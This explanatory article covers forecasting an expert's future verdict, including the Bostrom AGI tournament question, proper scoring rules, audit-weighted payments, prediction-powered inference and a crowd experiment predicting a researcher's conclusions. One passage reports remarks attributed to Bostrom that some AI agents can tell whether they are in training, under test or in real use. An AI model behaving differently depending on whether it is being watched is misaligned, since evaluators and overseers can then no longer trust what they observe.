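# Forecasting What an Expert Will Conclude

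## What does it mean to forecast an expert's future belief?

To forecast an expert's future belief is to predict the verdict that a particular person, court or panel (the "expert") will reach after thinking a question through. Most forecasts are about events, such as an election result or the price of oil next March, and anyone can check the stated probability against what happened. When the forecast is about an expert's belief, the expert's verdict determines who forecast well. Lawyers make such forecasts informally whenever they advise a client on how a judge is likely to rule. Since about 2016, a few researchers have tried to do it systematically, with numerical probabilities and many forecasters at once, hoping to use a few hours of expert thought to guide the answers to hundreds of questions.

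In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, included one such question in a tournament on threats to humanity. Question 51 asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI loosely means an AI system with the full breadth of human mental ability. Bostrom, the expert whose belief was being forecast, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a well-known book on the dangers of machines that surpass that ability. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, put the chance at 1%. AI specialists, whom the organisers call domain experts, were also forecasters on this question and put it at 9%.

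The 9% figure is shaky because it is the median of only five specialists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar, reports it alongside the median of roughly thirty superforecasters. During the tournament, the spread of the specialists' estimates on this question tripled, which can happen in a group of five when one person changes their mind. The superforecasters' spread shrank by about two fifths. Both groups thought a later affirmation was much more likely. The superforecasters gave 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, while the specialists gave 46% and 87%.

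### A verdict in place of a fact

The question is about Bostrom rather than simply about AGI, probably because people who use the term "AGI" do not agree on what it means. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen told an audience at Google DeepMind that the concept may not be well defined, and that powerful AI lies on a continuum with no single point of arrival. Two months later, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man offered a definition, a test or a threshold.

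An organiser can respond by writing a definition. The 2022 tournament did this for another question, which asked when "advanced AI" would arrive. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from about 100 hours of play. Each item can be checked, but hardly anyone cares about *Montezuma's Revenge* for its own sake. A system could also meet the whole list without being what people mean by AGI, or be what they mean and still fail an item.

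Forecasts also vary widely with the definition used. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance to AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap systems that fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The survey defined "transformative AI" as a jump of more than 15% in world output over the previous record, and they gave that a 3.8% chance by the same year. Even the result of a fixed test is open to argument, because it can depend on the software around the model. The AGI Society notes that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

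Letting Bostrom decide the question avoids all this drafting. He has thought about machine intelligence for decades, he can weigh evidence that no question-writer foresaw in 2022, and he does not run a company that gains from the announcement. But the answer then depends partly on Bostrom himself: how strict his standard is, whether he states his view publicly, and even how long he lives. The forecasts for 2100 suggest that some forecasters forgot this. Unless a substitute judge takes over, the superforecasters' rise from 20.5% for 2050 to 74.8% for 2100 depends on Bostrom making the affirmation between the ages of 77 and 127. They may have expected great advances in medicine, but more probably they were forecasting only the technology.

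Superforecasters thought it more likely that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 (20.5%) than that AGI, in the survey's sense, would exist by 2070 (13%). The gap was wider for the AI specialists, at 46% against 20%. Taken literally, these forecasters expected Bostrom to affirm AGI well before machines could replace human labour. The comparison is rough, because the survey drew on more people, offered no reward for accuracy and set a demanding definition. Still, forecasting Bostrom's verdict was clearly no substitute here for forecasting whether AGI would exist under that definition.

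Bostrom has not yet said anything that would clearly resolve the question as yes. In September 2025, he described the world as on its way to AGI, which implies that it was not there yet (Al-Sibai, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). According to Shortform's *#2525* (2026), a summary of his interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan that July, he is unsure when AGI or superintelligence will arrive and thinks it might take only a few years.

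Two months after that interview, CINA Radio ran a much stronger headline, *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (2026). According to the item, which came from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Bostrom holds that AI agents have human-like consciousness "for all practical purposes". A Telugu-language account of what appear to be the same remarks, Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ ఇప్పటికే మనుషుల్లా ఆలోచిస్తోంది* (2026), is milder. It reports him as finding that some agents behave in certain situations as if they were self-aware, can tell whether they are in training, under test or in real use, and sometimes answer questions of moral philosophy better than many philosophers. None of this is a claim about AGI, since a system could be conscious or general without being both. But it does illustrate the practical difficulty that somebody else has to decide what an expert meant if the expert delivers the verdict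 in passing to journalists.

The 1% nonetheless looks low today. The forecasts date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the same superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to the gold-level performance that AI systems reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while the specialists gave it 8.6%. A forecaster starting now would have good reason to go above 1%, but how far above depends more on what Bostrom requires before he will use the word than on the next benchmark.

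### Truth, belief and verdict

The Bostrom case mixes up several things that are easier to tell apart in an invented example. Suppose a foundation wants to know whether a cheap water filter cuts childhood illness by at least a tenth. It can pay an epidemiologist to spend two days reading the trials. It also asks a forecaster to predict what the epidemiologist will conclude. This example involves four quantities.

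| Quantity | Value in the example | How the foundation could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | The filter falls short of a tenth (0%) | Perhaps never; at best from a large new trial |
| The expert's present belief | 40% | By asking today |
| The expert's belief after deliberation (the verdict) | 70% | By paying for two days' reading |
| The forecaster's own belief | 20% | By asking the forecaster about the filter, and not about the expert |

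The forecaster in this story privately puts the probability at 20%, because the largest trial relied on the memories of parents who knew whether they had a filter. But the forecaster also knows that this epidemiologist tends to trust large trials, and so predicts a verdict of 65%. The forecaster can honestly report both numbers, since the first is the forecaster's own belief and the second is a prediction of what the epidemiologist will believe.

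Whether 65% or 20% scores better depends on what the foundation scores it against. If the penalty is the squared distance from the verdict of 70%, the prediction of 65% gets a penalty of (0.65 − 0.70)² = 0.0025, while the private belief of 20% would get 0.25, a hundred times as much. If the penalty is instead the squared distance from the truth, 20% scores better, with a penalty of 0.04 compared with 0.4225 for 65%. A foundation that pays for predictions of the verdict will get the 65%, and unless it asks a further question, it will never hear about the parents' memories. Whether that does any harm depends on how accurate the expert's verdicts are.

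If the epidemiologist were an ideally consistent reasoner, the present belief of 40% would be the best available prediction of the 70% verdict, because it would equal the average of the verdicts the epidemiologist thinks possible, weighted by their chances. Suppose the epidemiologist expects to end at either 85% or 10%, with chances of 0.4 and 0.6. The average is then 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 10% = 40%. If it were higher, the epidemiologist ought to raise the present belief at once, before reading anything. To improve on the expert's first guess, a forecaster must therefore know something about the evidence, or about the epidemiologist, that the epidemiologist has not yet taken into account. A forecaster who expects 65% on average is claiming to know such a thing. The claim can be true, since people's quick guesses are far from ideal and an outsider may have read a trial that the expert has not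 opened.

### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for a stated outcome, and a single outcome can rarely show that it was wrong. If Bostrom affirms AGI in 2029, a forecaster who said 9% can correctly reply that events with a 9% chance sometimes happen. Assessing forecasts therefore requires averaging scores over many questions.

The quadratic score, or Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Lower scores are better. (Brier's original version adds the squares for both outcomes, so it is twice as large.) If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, the superforecasters' 1% will score (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801 and the specialists' 9% will score 0.8281. If he does not, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081.

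The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative otherwise. After an affirmation, the 1% forecast would score ln 0.01 = −4.61 and the 9% forecast −2.41. Without one, they would score −0.01 and −0.09. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, but a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets a logarithmic score of negative infinity. This difference matters for rare outcomes. If the superforecasters had said 0.1% instead of 1%, their Brier score after an affirmation would be almost the same, but their logarithmic score would fall from −4.61 to −6.91.

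Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting their real probabilities. For the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is p and reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, a forecaster who believes the chance is 9% expects a penalty of 0.09 + 0.82q and does best by reporting zero.

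We can use the same algebra to compare the two groups' forecasts before 2030. On the Brier score, the 1% forecast is better on average if the real chance of an affirmation is below 5%, and the 9% forecast is better if it is above 5%. On the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 3.7%.

Proper rules also work when the verdict is a probability, as with the epidemiologist's 70%. The forecaster then minimises the expected squared distance from the verdict by reporting the average of the verdicts they think possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. In every case, though, the rule rewards the forecaster for honestly reporting what they expect the verdict to be.

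Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of yes to each of 200 verdicts and about 140 come out as yes, the forecaster is well calibrated at 70%. Calibration is desirable, but forecasts can easily be calibrated without being informative. If half of all verdicts are yes, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but gives no information about which verdicts will be yes and has an average Brier score of 0.25. An equally well calibrated forecaster who says 90% on half the questions and 10% on the other half gets a better score of 0.09. The second forecaster scores better because they can tell which verdicts are more likely to be yes, an ability that calibration doesn't measure.

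Calibration also depends on what settles the questions. Suppose each of 100 claims gets a forecast of 80% that the expert will accept it, and the expert accepts 80 of them. The forecasts are calibrated to the expert's verdicts. But if only 60 of the claims are true, the same forecasts are 20 points too high as probabilities that the claims are true.

### Why anyone would want such forecasts

One motive is that expert time is scarce. A careful researcher who needs three hours to check a claim would need 900 hours, about half a working year, to check 300. If forecasters can anticipate most of the conclusions, the researcher can check a few claims and leave the rest to the forecasters. Forecasts are also numerical, so an organiser can combine and compare them more easily than a hundred memos.

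The other motive is that many important questions never resolve. No future event will reveal whether Britain would have industrialised without coal, or which of two research grants was the wiser use of money. Other questions do resolve, but long after the decision that depended on them. In both cases, an expert's judgment after research and reflection may be the closest thing to an answer available, and forecasts can be checked against it. The Bostrom question fits this motive, since nobody needed to spare him the work of answering it.

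The two motives carry different risks. When the aim is to save time, the organiser can often check the expert's verdict against the facts, though this takes extra time or money. If the facts will never be known, the organiser cannot distinguish an accurate forecast of a mistaken verdict from an accurate forecast of a correct one.

The idea developed over about four years. Paul Christiano described a version of it in 2016. In 2018, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and their colleagues worked on using software to predict slow judgments, and Ozzie Gooen published a more general proposal. In 2019, Gooen, Jacob Lagerros and others tried the idea with the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand as the expert. In 2020, Stuhlmüller ran a public competition to predict how the AI researcher Rohin Shah would revise a forecast.

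## How can a few verdicts discipline forecasts on hundreds of questions?

*Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) imagines a reviewer named Samantha, who scores the quality of research papers from 1 to 10. She is thorough and many people trust her scores, but there are far more papers than she can read, so other people forecast her scores. The organiser posts 100 papers, and the forecasters have a month to give probabilities for the scores she might give each one. The organiser then draws 10 of the papers at random, and Samantha reviews them in full. Her 10 verdicts show how good the forecasts were, and readers rely on the forecasts for the other 90 papers.

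Gooen points out that the time saved can go into better verdicts. A reviewer who normally gives a paper 4 hours could give 40 hours to each paper in the draw. Samantha would still spend 400 hours on her batch, but the forecasters would be predicting a far more careful verdict than she could have given to all 100 papers.

The draw has to come after the forecasts close. If the forecasters knew which 10 papers Samantha would review, they would study those and guess at the rest. Because they don't know, each paper has the same 10% chance of being reviewed, and an hour spent reading any one of them is equally likely to count toward their score. Because the draw is random, the forecasters' average accuracy on the 10 papers is also an unbiased estimate of their accuracy on all 100. Ten is a small sample, though, and Gooen expected outsiders to need several batches before they knew how far to trust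 the forecasters and how best to combine their answers.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody checks

A 10% chance of an audit also cuts the expected reward for careful work to a tenth. Suppose that reading a paper properly takes an hour and earns a forecaster an extra $30 on average when Samantha reviews every paper. If she reviews one in ten and the prizes stay the same, that hour earns only $3 on average, and most people will skim the abstract instead.

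The organiser can fix this by dividing each payment by the probability of an audit. If a forecast earns a score of S dollars and the audit probability is p, the forecaster gets S/p when Samantha audits the paper and nothing when she doesn't. Expected pay is then

p × S/p + (1 − p) × 0 = S,

which does not depend on p. At a 10% audit rate, careful reading brings a one-in-ten chance of an extra $300, which is again worth $30. Honest reporting remains the best policy, because a proper scoring rule stays proper when the organiser multiplies every score by the same number.

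The division matters even more when the forecasts influence which question gets a verdict. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who asks forecasters how likely each of two developers is to finish a project on time, then hires the one with the better forecast. Only the forecast for the hired developer gets a score. Suppose the forecasts stand at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, and a newcomer believes they should be 70% and 80%. An honest report earns the newcomer nothing, because the manager hires B, whose forecast was already right in the newcomer's view. The newcomer does better by pretending that B is incompetent, so that the manager hires A. Chen and colleagues proved that the manager can make honesty the best policy only by choosing partly at random, with some chance of hiring each developer. The simplest rule that then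 works is to divide the score by the probability the manager had of hiring the developer who got the job.

The drawback of the rule is that pay depends on chance. If a forecast always scores S, the variance of its payment is S²(1 − p)/p, which roughly doubles each time p halves. The table shows the effect for a forecast worth $10.

| Audit probability | Payment after an audit | Expected payment | Standard deviation |
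|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| 10% | $100 | $10 | $30 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10 | $99 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 | $316 |

Luck matters less when a forecaster answers many questions. A forecaster who answers 1,000 questions, each with an independent 5% chance of an audit, expects $10,000 with a standard deviation of about $1,400. The organiser can reduce the luck further by fixing the number of audits in advance, as Gooen does, so that chance affects only which questions are audited.

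Penalties grow with prizes. If a confident mistake costs $10 when the expert judges everything, it costs $1,000 at a 1% audit rate, which few forecasters would agree to risk. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) lists large worst-case losses for the organiser, along with erratic rewards, as a drawback of small selection probabilities. The arithmetic also works only if forecasters care solely about their average pay. People who dislike risk will value a 0.1% chance of $10,000 at less than $10, and may work less carefully for it.

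An organiser could try to avoid such long odds by also paying forecasters on the unaudited questions for agreeing with one another. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this choice for students who grade each other's essays. Students rewarded for agreement can agree without reading the essays, by grading on features they can all see at a glance, such as length, formatting and grammatical errors. Under a simpler rule, which the researchers had already used successfully in a large class for three years, a teaching assistant grades a random share of the essays. Students earn a reward for matching the assistant on those and a fixed reward for the rest. The researchers found that this rule needs fewer of the assistant's grades to make careful, honest grading worthwhile than any applicable scheme they knew of that also rewarded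 agreement. This result is a good reason to pay forecasters nothing, or a flat fee, for the 90 papers Samantha doesn't review.

### Correcting the unaudited forecasts

Audits also help to correct the forecasts that nobody checked. If Samantha's verdicts come out half a point below the forecasts for the same 10 papers, the forecasts for the other 90 are probably too high as well. The statistical method for making this correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. Their confidence intervals are valid whatever the model, and nothing in the method requires the predictions to come from a machine. With N forecasts and n audits, the estimator, which *PERRY* (2025) gives in the same form, is

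estimated mean verdict = mean forecast over all N questions + mean of (verdict − forecast) over the n audited questions.

A larger scheme has 1,000 claims and an expert with time to audit 50. Each verdict is a probability, like the epidemiologist's 70%. The forecasts average 0.62 over all 1,000 claims. On the 50 audited claims, the forecasts average 0.60 and the verdicts 0.55, so those forecasts are 0.05 too high on average. The estimated mean verdict over all 1,000 claims is therefore 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57.

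To see how much the forecasts help, suppose that verdicts vary from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that forecast errors (verdict minus forecast) have a standard deviation of 0.10. Without any forecasts, the average of 50 verdicts has a standard error of 0.25/√50, or about 0.035. With forecasts, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the forecasts divided by N, plus the variance of the errors divided by n. If the size of an error has nothing to do with the forecast, the forecasts have a variance of 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.0525, and the standard error is

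√(0.0525/1,000 + 0.01/50) ≈ 0.016.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.60, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 from the verdicts alone. Without forecasts, an organiser would need about 248 verdicts, five times as many, to match the narrower interval. At three hours each, that is about 740 hours of the expert's time instead of 150.

The gain is so large because the forecasts account for 84% of the variance in the verdicts. Gains in practice have been smaller. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues, 2024) used the method to measure the accuracy of image-recognition models, and to rank chatbots with GPT-4 predicting which answers people would prefer. The predictions increased the effective number of human judgments by up to 50%, so 50 judgments with predictions were as informative as at most 75 without them. In the example above, the gain would also be 50% if the forecast errors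 had a standard deviation of about 0.20.

Bad forecasts can make the estimate less precise. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.20 and were unrelated to the verdicts, the standard error would be about 0.046, which is larger than if the organiser ignored them. In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos addresses this by multiplying every forecast in the formula by a number between 0 and 1. The organiser estimates the best multiplier from the data, so useless forecasts get a weight close to zero. With enough audits, the estimate is then at least as precise as one from the verdicts alone.

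The correction improves the average forecast much more than it improves the forecast for any single claim. After 50 audits, the organiser knows that the forecasts are about 0.05 too high and can lower them all, but each will still typically differ from its verdict by around 0.10. Correcting each subject separately takes more audits. If the 50 audited claims are spread evenly over five subjects, each subject has 10, and its correction has a standard error of 0.10/√10, or about 0.03.

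Telling good forecasters from mediocre ones takes even longer. Suppose one forecaster's true average Brier score is 0.01 better than another's, and the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.10. After n audits, the standard error of the average gap is 0.10/√n, so the true gap is twice the standard error only after 400 audits. At Samantha's rate of 10 a month, that would take more than three years.

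### Predicting a trusted moderator

Most early proposals of this kind were about online discussion, where each judgment is quick but there are far too many for one person to make. In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016), Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, proposed having a trusted moderator judge a small share of the comments and a machine-learning model predict the moderator's decisions about the rest. The model would rely mainly on readers' votes, and would learn how each reader's votes relate to the moderator's decisions. A reader who reliably upvotes what the moderator hides would be as useful as one who reliably agrees with the moderator, and a reader who votes at random would have no influence.

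A year earlier, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had suggested a similar idea in *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets* (2015). Each upvote or downvote on a comment would be a bet on what a panel would decide about it. The panel would judge perhaps 1% of comments and settle the bets on those. For the other 99%, the betting odds would only determine how prominently the site displayed the comment. Anyone who posted a comment would have to place the first bet, in its favour.

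That compulsory bet became important when the cryptographer Wei Dai found a weakness in Christiano's version. Someone with many accounts could use them to mislead the model about what their votes mean, then exploit the error to hide comments that the moderator would have kept. Christiano first replied that the mathematics of such learning methods limits the damage, so that over a long series of comments the model's predictions should be almost as accurate as if it had given the false accounts no weight. But he conceded that his analysis left out incentives. An attacker who can gain influence this way has a reason to flood the site with poor comments that are hard to recognise as poor, so a small site could suffer badly even if the average error stays low. He thought the most workable defence was to admit newcomers through people existing members know, or to charge them a modest fee.

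Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, suggested using both proposals at once. The model would set the opening odds, people could bet against it when they saw it making a mistake, and the moderator would review the comments on which the bets conflicted most. Christiano liked the combination but thought that the deposit, rather than the betting itself, would stop the attack, because it makes every attempt cost something. Lumifer, a commenter, objected that a site which demands deposits will get very few contributions. That seems right for casual discussion, but it is less of a worry for a scheme like Gooen's, in which only the organiser chooses the papers.

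Rare audits also give people little reason to bet their own money. Buterin's later version, *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (2018), has a moderator called Doug who can inspect fewer than one post in 10,000, and it returns all stakes on the posts he never sees. A bettor who stakes $10 at even odds, with a 90% chance of being right, has an expected profit of $8 if Doug inspects the post. If the chance of inspection is one in 10,000, the expected profit falls to $0.0008, and the bettor would have to stake $100,000 to bring it back to $8. Buterin also suggested making an audit more likely for posts that attract more money, which helps with large bets. One reader who tried the design on a Reddit forum about cryptocurrency found that most bets against spam would go unopposed and so win nothing, although each one cost a fee to place. Gooen's scheme avoids this problem as long as the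 organiser puts up the prizes and no score falls below zero, because the forecasters then risk only their time.

Buterin also noticed that Doug could bet on his own decisions, a danger with any expert whose verdicts settle bets. He proposed replacing Doug with a group too large to conspire. An organiser who needs one particular person's judgment would have to forbid that person, and anyone in their confidence, from betting.

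### Choosing what to audit

If questions are drawn at random, the expert spends most of their time on ones that the forecasters have already got right. Christiano's comments on Dai's post describe an alternative in which forecasters who disagree fund the expert's review through their bets. Suppose one bettor thinks there is a 70% chance that the moderator will approve a comment and another thinks 40%. The first will pay up to $70 for a ticket worth $100 if the moderator approves, and the second will pay up to $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the moderator doesn't. A site that sells both tickets at those prices collects $130 and pays out $100 either way, which leaves $30 for the moderator's time. If the bettors will risk only a tenth as much, the site is left with $3 and the moderator doesn't have to review the comment. Because the $30 comes from the bettors, they also have a reason to settle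 the matter themselves first.

Under this rule, anyone who thinks the prevailing forecast is wrong can force an audit by betting against it. But somebody has to notice the mistake, and another commenter, ChristianKl, pointed out that few people may look at a given comment. Also, if forecasters all wrongly assume that Samantha gives high scores to famous authors, no disagreement will trigger an audit, and they may repeat the mistake for years. Random audits will eventually catch it.

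Gooen compares an expert who chooses which questions to audit to a news editor who skims a long draft and challenges the doubtful passages. This uses the expert's time well, but forecasters may then work only on the questions they expect the expert to pick. If the choice depends on their forecasts, they can also avoid an audit by moving a doubtful forecast closer to everyone else's. The rule from Chen and colleagues prevents this, as long as every question has some chance of an audit and the organiser divides each payment by that chance.

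Audits can also favour important questions. Gooen suggests a higher audit probability where a better forecast would be worth more, so that forecasters put more effort into those questions. This works if the payment after an audit is the same for every question, because a question with a 20% chance of an audit is then worth four times as much to a forecaster as one with a 5% chance. If the organiser instead divides each payment by the audit probability, expected pay is equal across questions, so the organiser has to offer larger prizes for the important ones.

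The correction is also more complicated when some claims are more likely to be audited than others. Suppose forecasters disagree about 100 of the 1,000 claims, and the forecasts for those 100 are 0.20 too high on average, while the other 900 are right on average. Over all 1,000 claims, the forecasts are then 0.02 too high. An organiser who audits 50 disputed claims and applies the result to everything will subtract 0.20, ten times too much. The solution is again to use the audit probability, this time by dividing each audited error by its claim's chance of selection, adding up the results and dividing by N, the total number of questions. An error on a claim that was unlikely to be selected then counts for more. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, and Boyeau and colleagues describe prediction-powered inference as a close relative of it.

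An uneven draw can give a more precise average than an even one if the results are weighted correctly. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the disputed claims and 0.06 on the others. With 50 evenly drawn audits, the average for these 1,000 claims has a standard error of about 0.016. If the organiser instead draws 16 of the 50 at random from the disputed claims and 34 from the rest, the standard error falls to about 0.011, roughly the same as with 100 evenly drawn audits. Most of the audits still go to undisputed claims, because there are nine times as many of them. For most purposes, the best plan is probably a random draw that gives disputed or important questions a higher chance of selection and all others a minimum chance.

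It is less clear how many audits a scheme needs in total. Dagon, a commenter on Dai's post, doubted that any such system could work without far more judgments from trusted people. Christiano replied that he knew of no lower limit, since a moderator who charged a very high fee for each decision might have to make very few. The payment rule supports him on motivation, because larger prizes can make up for rarer audits. But larger prizes do not make the corrections more precise or show sooner which forecasters are good. Christiano acknowledged that bettors need to see some decisions to learn how the moderator thinks.

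### Dividing the money between forecasters and the expert

An organiser with a fixed budget must divide it between forecasts and verdicts. Gooen's later essay *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* argues for spending little on verdicts. Its example is a judge who will say, ten years from now, how much a policy added to GDP. The forecasters post the evidence they find in their comments, so the judge can start from it. If the forecasts are well calibrated, they already average over whatever the judge's further research might turn up, so for the forecasters that research only adds luck to the scoring. Gooen concludes that the judge should learn roughly what the forecasters knew and check that their probabilities were reasonable, but need not discover anything new.

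The standard errors give some independent support for spending on forecasters. Doubling the audits from 50 to 100 cuts the standard error of the correction by about 29%. Reducing the standard deviation of forecast errors from 0.10 to 0.07 would do the same, and would also improve the answers to the 950 claims that the expert never sees. Extra audits would leave nearly all of those answers as uncertain as before.

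However, Gooen's argument assumes calibration, as Gooen acknowledges, and the organiser can check calibration only through verdicts. A judge who learns everything from the forecasters' comments may also miss what they all missed. Gooen expects forecasters to want the judge to see their evidence because it will generally support their forecasts, but this also gives them little reason to mention evidence against those forecasts. In the 2018 post, Gooen warned that forecasters who learn which arguments Samantha likes could bias her, though their summaries might speed up her work. If she simply adopts their conclusions, their forecasts will look accurate even if they are wrong.

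The organiser could reduce this risk by having Samantha judge a few of the audited papers before she reads any of the forecasters' comments, and the rest with the comments in front of her. If she then read the comments on those first few papers and scored the papers again, the difference between her two scores for each paper would show how much the forecasters were influencing her.

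## Can a crowd predict what one researcher will conclude?

In the autumn of 2019, Gooen, Lagerros and their colleagues put a real researcher in Samantha's place. Elizabeth Van Nostrand writes "epistemic spot checks", blog posts in which she investigates a few claims from a book to decide whether to trust it. She had published more than ten, so forecasters could study how she weighs evidence. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, published that December, describes the work as an exploration rather than a controlled experiment, because the organisers tested several ideas at once and changed the plan along the way.

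### Ten claims about the Industrial Revolution

The book was *The Unbound Prometheus*, David Landes's history of how western Europe industrialised. Van Nostrand took ten claims from it and added a question about the reliability of the book as a whole. One claim was that Britain, before it industrialised, had laws more favourable to industry than continental Europe did. Another question was what percentage of the British wage the average French worker earned. She rated the importance of each claim from 1 to 10, then spent three minutes on a first estimate, which the organisers call her prior.

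Her estimates were distributions instead of single numbers. For most claims, she drew a curve over the range from 0% to 100% to show where she expected her belief to settle after ten more hours of research. A wider curve meant she was less sure where it would settle. In an earlier round, on a book about the fall of Rome, she considered whether cheap mass-produced goods had disappeared from Britain by 600 AD, and she drew a bell curve from 64% to 93%.

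Forecasters had a few weeks to enter their own curves on Foretold, an online forecasting platform. Each curve predicted the distribution Van Nostrand would give for a claim after about 45 minutes of research. Her distribution was itself a prediction of what she would believe after ten hours. Forecasters could see her priors and the current aggregate, and they could post sources and arguments in the comments.

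The 19 forecasters came from a mailing list of people interested in such experiments. The organisers had met many of them through other forecasting sites or at events connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some were about as skilled as superforecasters, while others were good with numbers but had forecast less. Each received a base payment, plus a reward that depended on how far they beat the aggregate. The organisers doubled the payments after seeing the results, because their scoring had been too harsh.

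After the forecasts closed, a random draw picked eight of the ten claims. Van Nostrand had six hours to judge them and spent less time on those that quickly became obvious. She began with a list of the forecasters' sources and arguments, from which the organisers had removed all predictions and opinions. After reaching her verdicts, she saw the full comments and forecasts and could change her mind, but she kept all eight verdicts.

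The organisers also tested whether her verdicts were stable. She drew two of the eight claims at random and researched each for another three hours. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and gave new answers. The organisers concluded that she was highly consistent.

### How well the forecasters did

The aggregate was a simple average of the 19 forecasters' final distributions. The organisers scored it against Van Nostrand's verdicts with a version of the logarithmic score, on which a perfect forecast gets 0. It averaged about −0.5. Van Nostrand's own three-minute priors averaged about −4, as did the aggregate of a second group, whom the organisers hired online afterwards.

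As a rough guide, the organisers compare −0.5 to the score for giving a 70% chance to something that then happens, and −4 to the score for giving it about 5%. These figures fit base-2 logarithms, where each point lost halves the probability, so −1 corresponds to 50%, −2 to 25% and −4 to about 6%. A gap of 3.5 points therefore means the probability differs by a factor of about 11. The organisers acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the forecasts were whole distributions rather than probabilities of a yes.

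Much of that gap could have come from correcting overconfidence, rather than from knowing things Van Nostrand had not thought of in three minutes. Suppose her prior is a bell curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and her verdict is centred on 65%, a value her prior made very unlikely. If a forecaster keeps the same centre but triples the standard deviation to 15 points, the score at 65% improves by about 4.2 points, which is more than the whole gap between the priors and the aggregate. A forecaster could make this change without knowing anything about the Industrial Revolution, just by knowing that people's three-minute guesses tend to be too confident.

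The organisers suspected something similar. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question. One of their explanations is that forecasters helped mainly by adding uncertainty, so an average of two or three curves was already wide enough. Another is that the first person to answer most questions was also one of the best in the group. They also thought later forecasters might have stayed close to the aggregate because they could see it. To test the first explanation, an organiser could widen each of Van Nostrand's priors by a fixed factor and compare the result with the crowd's score. If the widened priors did about as well, an organiser could save most of the forecasters' fees.

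The second group came from Positly, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They earned about $15 an hour, and the top three each got a $35 bonus. The 19 recruits beat them on every question. If the two groups were equally good and the questions independent, the chance of the recruits doing this would be under 1%. The difference in average scores is less conclusive, since the two groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for 80% to 90% of the run.

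The recruits probably predicted Van Nostrand better, but it is hard to say why. The crowdworkers did not know that she had chosen the claims and would judge them, so they could not study her earlier posts. They also put in less effort and did not use Foretold's more flexible curves, which protect a forecaster against large losses. Any of these could explain part of the recruits' advantage, as could their experience.

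Another possible explanation is that many of the recruits, who moved in the same circles as Van Nostrand, shared her doubts about conventional history. If so, some could have predicted her verdicts by reporting their own views, and their success would be weak evidence that they could predict an expert with a different outlook. To tell prediction apart from agreement, the organisers would have needed to ask each forecaster for a personal opinion as well as a prediction.

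### What the forecasts were worth

The organisers calculated a benefit-cost ratio by dividing the information the forecasters provided, as a fraction of what Van Nostrand's own research provided, by the forecasters' cost as a fraction of hers. A ratio above 100% would mean that forecasters provided more information than she did for the same money. The companion essay, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, gives the ratio as 73% in its introduction and 72% in its results, presumably because of rounding.

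To measure the benefit, the organisers treated the average of Van Nostrand's final distribution as the truth. They then calculated how much more probability her verdict put on that value than her prior did, and did the same for the aggregate. They gave more weight to more important claims. The table shows this calculation for one invented claim, using bell curves and natural logarithms.

| | Centre | Standard deviation | Log score at 70% | Gain over prior |
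|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-minute prior | 50% | 20 points | −4.41 | 0 |
| Verdict | 70% | 5 points | −2.53 | 1.89 |
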